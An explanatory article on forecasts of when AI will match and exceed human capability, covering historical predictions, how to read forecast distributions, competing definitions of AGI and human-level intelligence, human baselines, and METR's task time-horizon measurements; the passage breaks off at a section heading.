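# Forecasting when machines will exceed human capability, and how far to trust the forecasts

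## What the forecasts claim and how to read one

Forecasts of machine intelligence are predictions of when computers will match human ability and when they will exceed it. Researchers have made them since the earliest days of computing, and futurists, survey organisations and AI companies now make them too. Forecasters use several names for the event. Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in the surveys of the research group AI Impacts, means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system at or above human level across most cognitive tasks, though each forecaster sets a different exact test for it. Superintelligence means a system far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most forecasts predict that machines will improve noticeably over short periods, approach human ability, match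 it and then exceed it.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

That outline contains an improvement claim, a parity claim and an overtaking claim. The improvement claim is that capability changes noticeably within months or a few years. Anyone can test it by giving successive systems the same tasks and comparing the scores. The parity claim is that machines come to match people. Testing it requires human results on the same tasks, from a stated group of people under stated conditions, and a range of tasks wide enough to justify the phrase "human level". The overtaking claim is that machines then surpass people. Testing it requires tasks on which even the best people score below the maximum, because a machine cannot outscore people who already get 100%.

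A rising score supports only the claim that systems are improving. If systems score 20%, 40% and 60% on a test in three successive years, the human score could still be 70% or 95%. The curve could flatten at 65%, and the test could leave out most of what people do at work. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1982 magazine article on the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of assuming that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine.

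The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge believed machines would rapidly overtake humans, but *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) also describes how they might improve without ever matching us. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers thought, which would have left the computers of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would then have very powerful machines that never "wake up".

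Matching humans does not guarantee exceeding them either. A system might reach human level by imitating people and then have nobody better to imitate. A machine can also exceed humans at one task before it matches them at others. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic and has no other skill. A forecaster who says that machines will "pass humans" therefore has to specify the tasks.

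### What the early forecasts rested on

The mathematician Alan Turing gave the parity claim an exact test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In his imitation game, an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. This standard is much lower than HLMI. He also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", but gave no date. In a 1951 talk, he said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably outstrip human powers before long.

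Turing admitted that his case for the fifty years was thin. He cited estimates of the brain's storage that ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, leaned towards the low end, and guessed that a billion digits would be enough for the imitation game. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so some sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion). He preferred a quicker route, in which programmers would build a simple "child" machine and then educate it. The rest of his case was largely analogy, in passages he described as "recitations tending to produce belief". In one, he noted that a neutron entering an atomic pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, while in a larger pile the disturbance keeps growing. He asked whether an idea could set off a similarly growing response in a machine.

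Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, reasoned directly from improvement to parity with humans. In a 1957 talk quoted by Muehlhauser, he said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that these abilities would increase rapidly until they covered the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. His best-known line, which many writers date to 1965 and Muehlhauser to 1960, is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In context, the claim is less bold than it sounds. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so they would go on doing the jobs in which the machines' lead in productivity was smallest. Being able to do a job is also not enough to count as HLMI, which requires a machine to do it better and more cheaply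 than people.

In a 1965 passage that Vinge reproduces, I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime cryptographer, made the classic argument that machines would overtake people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

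The argument has force, but it starts with a machine that has already surpassed every human, so it cannot show whether or when anyone will build one. It also doesn't specify how much each generation of machines improves on the last. If each gain is half the previous one, the total can never exceed twice the first gain. In Turing's analogy of an atomic pile, growth sustains itself only when each disturbance sets off more than one other. Whether AI research meets that condition is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement between short and long forecasts depends on the answer.

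Later forecasters could base their calculations on hardware trends. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2004) reviewed thirty years of his own forecasts. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performed about a trillion operations per second, while the computers AI researchers then used performed a million. The price of a transistor was falling a hundredfold every decade, so he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble the necessary power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s no such programme was in prospect, and he estimated that a supercomputer project funded like the weapons laboratories would need about twenty years. In the mid-1980s he raised his estimate of the brain to 10 trillion operations per second and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030.

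Moravec based his later estimate on the retina. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he compared its edge and motion detectors with computer-vision programs and estimated that it performs the equivalent of 1,000 million instructions per second. Because the brain is about 100,000 times larger, he put its total at 100 trillion. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. But in *Rise of the Robots*, he gave 2050 as the date by which robots with computers of the same power would start to rival human intelligence, decades after he expected the hardware to be available. His adviser John McCarthy, another founder of the field, held that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that what was missing was theory. Hardware trends cannot settle that dispute because they don't measure progress in theory.

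Vinge combined the hardware trend with Good's argument. He based his timing largely on the steady improvement of computers and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived "before 2005 or after 2030". He gave little argument for the step from parity to overtaking, but saw "little doubt" that if a human-equivalent machine was possible, a more intelligent one would follow shortly. A human-equivalent mind on faster hardware would at least think faster, which he called "weak superhumanity". He doubted that superhuman intelligence was only a matter of speed, and asked whether a dog's mind would reach any human insight after a thousand years of running at high speed.

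The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects parity in 2029, with a single AI matching people at every task they can perform, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, which he and others call the Singularity. He kept to both dates in an interview with the radio programme Science Friday, citing 81 years of computing progress that form a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means growth by a constant factor each year. He ties the Singularity to the moment when new hardware is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, sees no clear reason why a transformation should wait for that multiple, since he already expects human-level machines well before it. The calculation might give a latest date for the transformation,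 but it does not show why the date should be 2045.

### Reading a date as a distribution

Several of these authors gave more than a year, and much of their meaning is in the qualifications. In 1959, as Muehlhauser records, Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. This estimate assumed that the brain would be built within the next hundred years, which he thought "odds on", or more likely than not. His forecast has a central guess of 1979, a range, a condition and a rough probability for the condition, though a newspaper would probably have printed only the year.

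A full forecast is a probability distribution that divides 100% of the forecaster's belief among the possible dates and the possibility that the event does not happen in the period covered. The table below shows an invented example.

| Arrival of the event | Probability | Probability that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 9% |
| 2028 | 14% | 23% |
| 2029 | 11% | 34% |
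| 2030 | 9% | 43% |
| 2031 | 8% | 51% |
| 2032–2035 | 13% | 64% |
| 2036–2050 | 10% | 74% |
| 2051–2100 | 6% | 80% |
| Not this century | 20% | – |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, here 2031. Both correctly summarize the same belief, and they differ by three years because the possible dates extend much further after the mode than before it. It is easy to read too much into the mode. This forecaster considers 2028 the most likely year but still gives an 86% chance that the event won't happen then, and "not this century" is more probable than any single year in the table. The forecast has no average date, because a fifth of the probability has no date attached.

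An interval gives a range and the probability that the date falls inside it. The middle 50% of this distribution leaves out the earliest quarter and the latest quarter, and it runs from 2029 to some point after 2050. The middle 80% starts in 2028 and doesn't end this century, because more than 10% of the probability lies beyond 2100. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised by a date "before 2005 or after 2030", which gives a range but no probability, so readers can't tell how confident he was.

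A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. Moravec's 1974 forecast of ten years depended on an Apollo-sized effort. There was no such effort, which is little evidence for or against his arithmetic. Conditions also change summary figures such as the median. Suppose the forecaster in the table reports a median "given that the event happens this century". The forecaster gives that an 80% chance, so the conditional median is the year when the last column reaches 40%, half of 80%. The median moves from 2031 to 2030, although the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. The shift is larger when the condition excludes more probability, so comparing a conditional median with an unconditional one can suggest a disagreement that does not exist.

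### The "delay" of AI 2027

Newspapers confused these summaries in January 2026. AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI takes over its own programming during 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. In late December the group published a new forecasting model, and several outlets reported that it had pushed its forecast back. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described 2027 as the group's original "most likely year" for automated coding. It compared the old scenario with new forecasts of the 2030s for that milestone and 2034 for superintelligence. By those dates, the forecast for superintelligence had moved back about seven years.

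The comparison mixed different statistics. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the year 2027 had been a mode. The new dates in The Independent came from one run of the model with every uncertain input at its median value. Those dates can differ considerably from the median dates, which come from many runs with inputs drawn at random. The inputs were also those of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, who expects later dates than Kokotajlo, but the reports treated the output as Kokotajlo's view. The Washington Post made the simpler error of comparing the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.

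Comparing medians for the same event and the same person gives a fairer picture. The group defines AGI as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when AI 2027 appeared and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. If a bare year stands for its midpoint, as the group assumes, Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half.

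The reporters were right that the forecasts had lengthened but wrong about the starting point, since neither man's median had been 2027 at publication. The Independent even quoted Kokotajlo as saying, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". The group is partly to blame, and concedes that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. The year in the scenario's title was also likely to stick in readers' minds, whatever the text said about uncertainty.

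Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by decades before this revision moved it later by a few years. AI Futures Project lists it as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 from December 2022 until early 2025. The 2070 figure deserves less weight than the later ones because it is reconstructed from a 30% chance by 2040, but the shift from 2050 to 2027 is still more than two decades.

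As of October 2026, published forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ by more than two decades. Some forecasters name 2027, while the median expert on a large panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute names 2050. The panel's definition of AGI is demanding, and its median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

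## Defining the event to be forecast

Part of that spread exists because forecasters are predicting dates for different events. "Machines surpass humans" is too vague to forecast, since two honest observers could look at the same machine and disagree about whether it had happened. A forecaster has to add enough detail for a neutral judge to decide whether a system qualifies.

### The choices a forecaster has to make

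HLMI, the broadest definition, covers all tasks, so no judge could check every one. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used it in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The forecasting site Metaculus instead chose four tests, including a maths exam and a video game, for *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early wording of its question about "weakly general AI". A judge can check these tests, but a system might pass them without having the broad ability they are meant to represent.

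Defining the event as the automation of a percentage of tasks is a compromise, and the forecast depends heavily on the percentage chosen. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Their median forecasts gave AI an even chance of being able to automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do within 25 years, and 99% within 50, so the last nine percentage points doubled the forecast time. OpenAI's founding charter uses a looser phrase, "most economically valuable work". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that this phrase doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means.

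The humans in the comparison must be defined just as carefully. Metaculus describes its four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares machines with a professional who is better than nine in ten of their colleagues. The institute also fixes the comparison at 2025 performance. Without a fixed year, the standard would keep rising as professionals used AI to improve their own work.

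Whether a system qualifies can also depend on its cost. A system that needs a million dollars of computing to do an hour's work could satisfy Metaculus's definition, which sets no cost limit, but could not count as HLMI. The Forecasting Research Institute allows a running cost of up to five times that of the equivalent human labour. Forecasters have paid less attention to reliability. Metaculus requires a system to pass its Turing test "reliably", but none of the definitions in the table below sets a success rate for long pieces of work.

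Definitions that otherwise look alike differ on whether they include physical work. Metaculus's harder question, about the "first general AI system", includes assembling a detailed model car. The prediction market Manifold reproduces that question as *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves out physical tasks altogether.

The forecaster must also say whether a system merely has to exist or whether people have to be using it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages:

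- **Capability:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** widely used products or workflows include the ability, but its broad effects on society have not yet appeared.
- **Societal transformation:** the ability begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

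The stages can be far apart in time. In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, though this is evidence of deployment, not transformation. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

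The last choice is who judges whether the event has happened. Metaculus accepts a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers, who may have an interest in the answer. The question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on any dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether a majority of its own panel will agree that AGI exists, so its forecast is partly about the panel's future opinions. Regulators could avoid such judgments by setting a threshold for the computation used in training. Sarma and colleagues consider that measure comparatively easy to observe but crude, because the same amount of computation can produce different capabilities and companies can game the threshold.

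Some very important events may be impossible to confirm. One thing people mean by "timelines", according to a November 2026 post on the blog thezvi, is the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Nobody could be sure of that date even after it had passed.

### Eight definitions side by side

The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. The last three definitions in the table come from the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of how AI could automate AI research.

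| Event | What the system must do | Cost or computing limit | Physical work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Do every task better than human workers, unaided. Ignore aspects where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury. Feasibility counts, not adoption. | Cheaper than human workers | Included | No judge |
| Full automation of labour | Meet the same standard for every occupation. It is enough that such machines could be built. | Cheaper than human workers | Included | No judge |
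| Metaculus: "weakly general AI" (early wording) | As one unified system: reliably pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award; score at least 90% on a Winograd test of language understanding; reach the 75th percentile on the SAT maths section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data; learn the game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | None | None | Demonstration or credible developer statement; a three-person vote settles disputes |
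| Metaculus: "first general AI system" (Manifold's copy) | As one unified system: pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio; assemble a model car from instructions; score at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a broad question set; solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems with its first answer | None | A 1:8 scale Ferrari or equivalent | Demonstration, credible developer statement or three-person vote, whichever comes first |
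| Forecasting Research Institute panel: AGI | Be commercially available and outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its economically useful non-physical tasks | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour | Excluded | Majority of the panel |
| Automated coder | Replace an AI project's entire coding staff, so that the project moves as fast without human coders as it would with human coders and no AI | 5% of the project's computing | None | No judge |
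| Superhuman AI researcher | Qualify as an automated coder and also match the research judgment of a staff whose members are all as skilled as the project's best researcher | 1% of the project's computing for research, 5% for coding | None | No judge |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model's test, it must be able to automate 95% of US remote jobs fully, after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources. | Any 10% of those jobs on half of US AI computing | None | No judge |

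The AI Futures Project's tests are thought experiments in which someone drops the future system into the present day. Most of the evidence would be available only to the company that owns the system. The test for top-expert-dominating AI is also looser than its description. A system could take over 95% of remote jobs by working as well as the people who now hold them, without matching the best expert in each field.

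Wordings also change over time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a superhuman AI researcher arrives at roughly the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The earlier version used the best researcher at one project as the comparison.

### How far the definition moves the date

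In late October 2025, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI on 17 October 2027, according to the page for Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The same page gave June 2033 for the first general AI system, so harder tests moved the forecast date more than five and a half years later.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found a much larger difference, with a median of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. On that reading, full automation cannot come after HLMI, yet the forecasts put it 69 years later. Earlier surveys also found large gaps. In the 2022 survey, the medians were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation. *When Will AI Exceed Human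 Performance?* (2017) reported that the 2016 survey put HLMI about 45 years away and full automation 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause of the gap, but they offer several possible explanations. One is that they told only the people answering about HLMI to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", which makes the 2047 figure a conditional forecast and the 2116 figure an unconditional one. A rough calculation suggests that this cannot explain the whole gap. The survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so if the probability rose evenly, it would be about 30% in 2037. Full automation had only a 10% chance by 2037. For disruption alone to reduce 30% to 10%, respondents would have to expect a two-thirds chance that, within fourteen years, a disruption would be severe enough to prevent full automation.

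Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Their other answers give this limited support. Before the question on full automation, the survey asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science, healthcare practitioners, management and the arts. Healthcare includes surgeons, but none of the five categories is a manual trade.

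Those answers fit better with another proposed explanation, that thinking about particular jobs makes people more cautious. The same respondents had already given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Someone who has just pictured the hardest parts of a surgeon's job, or of their own, may find it less plausible that machines will soon do everything.

The remaining suggestion is that respondents read full automation as requiring companies to adopt the machines, although the question included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". This is an easy mistake, and Sarma and colleagues make it themselves when they describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted most of their report, so the error is only weak evidence about how respondents read the question, though the human reviewers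 also missed it.

If both questions describe the same event, the gap shows how much wording can change an expert's answer, and neither date deserves much confidence on its own. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore combines the two sets of answers into one estimate. It also finds that others have reported the HLMI figures far more widely, which makes the survey look more favourable to early dates than it was. But if respondents did have two events in mind, the combined figure doesn't forecast either of them.

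Other forecasters give almost the same date for quite different definitions. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which covers almost all cognitive work, would arrive before 2028. The dates are close because these forecasters expect automated AI researchers to build the more general system quickly. Someone who doubts this would put the dates further apart, so how much the definition matters depends partly on how fast the forecaster expects progress to be.

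### One system under eight definitions

Suppose a system beats experts on every written test but fails one long task in five and cannot handle objects. Despite its test scores, it is not HLMI and has not achieved full automation of labour, because the first covers every task, including wiring a house, and the second covers every occupation, including surgery.

The system also fails to meet Metaculus's definition of the first general AI system, because it cannot build the model car. The judge would need to ask why it cannot handle objects, since Metaculus allows suitable robotic equipment and a system that merely lacked a body would get a chance to try. The system would probably qualify as weakly general AI, because none of the four tests for that involves handling objects or a long piece of work. It might still fail the Turing test or the video game, since good exam results do not guarantee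 success at either.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the Metaculus definition with the model car as too strict in one respect and too lenient in another. Meeting the definition may be harder than automating remote jobs or helping with research, because robotics lags behind other abilities. But it doesn't test for long independent work or new scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The hypothetical system would be an example if it had a working robot arm.

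The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI does not require hands, but it does count the system's failures on long tasks. Suppose a strong professional completes 95% of long tasks and the system completes 80%. The system can do worse than the professional on up to 10% of the tasks in each occupation and still pass. If long tasks make up 5% of a translator's work and 30% of a lawyer's, it passes for translators but fails for lawyers. It is therefore not AGI, because it must pass for every occupation. To count as AGI, a system that did so would also have to be on sale and within the cost limit.

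A system that fails on 20% of its tasks might still be an automated coder, because that test concerns the speed of the whole project. If the company can recognise a failed attempt and each new attempt is independent, three tries reduce the failure rate from 20% to 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Retrying does not help if the system always fails on the same tasks or its errors go unnoticed. To count as a superhuman AI researcher, the system would also need excellent judgment about which experiments to run, which written tests barely measure. It would probably not be top-expert-dominating AI either, since a job is not fully automated if a person has to catch the failures.

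### Disagreement that definitions do not explain

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differences in definition explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

Forecasters who define the event the same way can still disagree about when it will happen. In January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same definition of AGI and the same forecasting model, but their medians were about four years apart. In November 2026, thezvi and the AI Futures Project used the same new evidence to forecast the same milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. The project's forecasters thought it likely to arrive in 2027, while thezvi put the chance somewhat below 50%.

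Definitions still affect what people do with a forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Grading instead of a single threshold

In 2024, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a framework that replaces the single threshold with a series of levels. Sarma and colleagues describe it as including a scale of autonomy, or how independently a system works. People who disagree about what "AGI" means can still compare the dates they forecast for each level, and each of those forecasts can be judged separately.

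Even with levels, someone still has to decide which tasks and which people define each step, and a judge still has to place each system on the scale. Uneven abilities make that difficult, because a system can be exceptional in one field and poor in another, and a single level hides the difference. A system's autonomy also depends partly on what it is allowed to do. If a company requires human approval for every action as a safety measure, its system will look less autonomous than it could be.

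In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score that compares AI systems with a well-educated adult. As Sarma and colleagues explain, the method adapts psychological tests designed for people and uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into separate abilities. It covers ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its later GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe weaknesses in long-term memory.

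The scores for each area are more informative than the total. Long-term memory storage is one of the ten areas, so if all ten count equally, a system that could store no new memories might still score 90%, although a person with the same deficit could hold few jobs. A system that scores 57% may have more than 43% of the work left, because the abilities it lacks may be the hardest to build. The tests may also measure less in machines than in people. Psychologists can infer a person's general ability from a few tests because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but a machine can know a great deal and remember nothing from yesterday. Because the standard is a well-educated adult, a perfect score would show that a machine had matched such a person, but not whether it had surpassed the best experts.

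## Measuring machines against people

Anyone who claims that a machine has surpassed people on an objective measure needs a set of tasks, a rule for scoring them, a human baseline (the results of a specified group of people on the same tasks) and equal conditions for the machine and the people.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes testing AI systems against a framework of human cognitive abilities, defines equal conditions as the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and access to outside tools. Even under these conditions, a program can attempt a problem a hundred times in parallel and submit its best answer, while a person usually gets one try. Whether to allow this depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a machine could replace a worker, the test should give it every advantage it would have in the job. Limiting both sides to one attempt is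 probably better for testing whether the machine reasons as well as a person on a new problem.

### Choosing the human baseline

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. This group suits questions about typical human ability but not a programming test, because most adults can't program and even a weak system would beat them. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long technical tasks, instead times people with expertise in the type of task. A system that easily beats the representative sample could still lose to these experts.

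The result also depends on how the tester combines individual scores. Suppose ten people each solve 60 out of 100 puzzles, and each puzzle is solved by at least one of them. The average person scores 60%, but the group scores 100%. A machine that solves 70 puzzles beats the average person but falls well short of the group. A headline could accurately give either 60% or 100% as "the human score".

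When few people take a test, a machine can appear to outperform people when it doesn't. Suppose a machine scores 72% and the people average 65%, with individual scores typically about 15 points from the average. If only five people took the test, the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about 46% to 84%, so the machine may well be worse than the wider population they came from. With a hundred people, the interval narrows to between 62% and 68%, and the machine's lead is probably real.

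Pay affects how hard people try. A flat hourly fee gives a tired participant little reason to persist with a difficult problem, whereas a bonus for correct answers encourages persistence. A bonus for speed may produce quicker but more careless work. If participants give up early because the pay is poor, their scores will understate human ability and make the machine look better by comparison.

The time limit can determine whether people or machines score higher. Suppose experts solve 40% of a set of problems in an hour and 85% in a day, while a machine solves 60% in ten minutes and then stops improving. The machine wins if the limit is an hour and loses if it is a day. The tools allowed can also change the result. If a biologist takes a test without a search engine, the test partly measures memory, which favors a machine trained on most of the published literature. But if the biologist can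 use the internet, someone has to check that no chatbot is supplying the answers, or the baseline will measure a person and a machine together.

Readers can judge these choices only if the tester reports them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and pay, how the developer recruited them, how much time they had, and any important differences between the human test and the machine's. It asks developers with no human baseline to explain why and to offer another way to interpret the score, such as earlier models' results or expert judgment.

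### How METR turns test results into hours

METR reports a model's ability as a length of time. The 50% time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The AI Futures Project has called METR's test the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

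1. People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks, which range from seconds to many hours of work, and METR records their times. The length of a task is the average time of the successful attempts. Where METR has no usable human time, it estimates one.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR marks its attempts as successes or failures.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of task length. Using the logarithm means that going from one minute to two counts as the same distance as going from one hour to two.
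4. METR finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has a simple form when written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

Here, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1, which is a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k).

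In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. The first is about 14 times the second, which makes k about 0.53. On that curve, doubling the task's length lowers the model's chance of success from 50% to 41%. The curve would also put the 99% horizon at about nine seconds, which is hardly believable for a model that does hours of programming. At such high success rates, a few broken or unfair tasks can determine the result, so the test can't measure the reliability that many employers would want.

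A horizon of 14 hours is measured in human working time, and the model might finish in twenty minutes or take two days. The horizon also does not show how the model's success rate compares with a person's, because the people who set the task lengths failed some tasks too, and METR leaves their failures out of the average.

That omission probably makes the models look worse than they are. If one programmer finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR's method gives the task a length of two hours, although most skilled people would need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons with failed attempts included, which raised them by 28–47%. Systematic errors in METR's timings could have a larger effect, in either direction. If those errors were as large as the typical difference between one skilled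 person and another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a reported five hours could be anything from about two to eleven and a half. The rate at which horizons grow changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they should.

Horizons also depend on which tasks METR chooses. In January 2026, it enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and corrected or removed some that were confusing or that models could pass without doing the work. It then recalculated the horizons of older models (METR, 2026). The table gives three of these horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

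| Model | Original tasks | Enlarged set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

GPT-5 had not improved between the two calculations. METR attributes most of the changes to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs, and a smaller share to new testing software. It considers the new, larger set of tasks better, but acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for selecting them and that the set measures something slightly different from the old one. All the tasks come from software engineering and research, so a five-hour horizon applies to that kind of work and not to nursing or negotiating.

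Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can do the shorter tasks in that range can usually do the longer ones. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

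### The 16-hour ceiling and the March correction

METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. The method needs tasks that a model often fails, and few remain. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of those and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated", meaning the best models scored too close to the maximum for the tasks to distinguish between them.

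A simplified example shows how unstable the figure becomes. Suppose the only evidence about a model's limit comes from ten 24-hour tasks, and the curve is as steep as the one for Claude Opus 4.6. If the model completes five tasks, its horizon is 24 hours, or three working days. If it completes seven, the odds of success rise from 1 to 2.33 and the horizon jumps to about 120 hours, or three working weeks. The two extra successes could easily be luck. METR's real calculation uses all the tasks, which steadies the result somewhat, but the shorter ones reveal little about a model that nearly always passes them.

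This is why METR gave the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, as "at least 16 hours". That figure doesn't show whether the true horizon was 17 hours or 70.

In the same month, METR corrected its statistical modelling, as it described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The January figures in the table above predate the correction. A 20% change is small compared with the confidence intervals, but the correction affected recent models most, and forecasters rely on those models when they extend the trend.

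### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests

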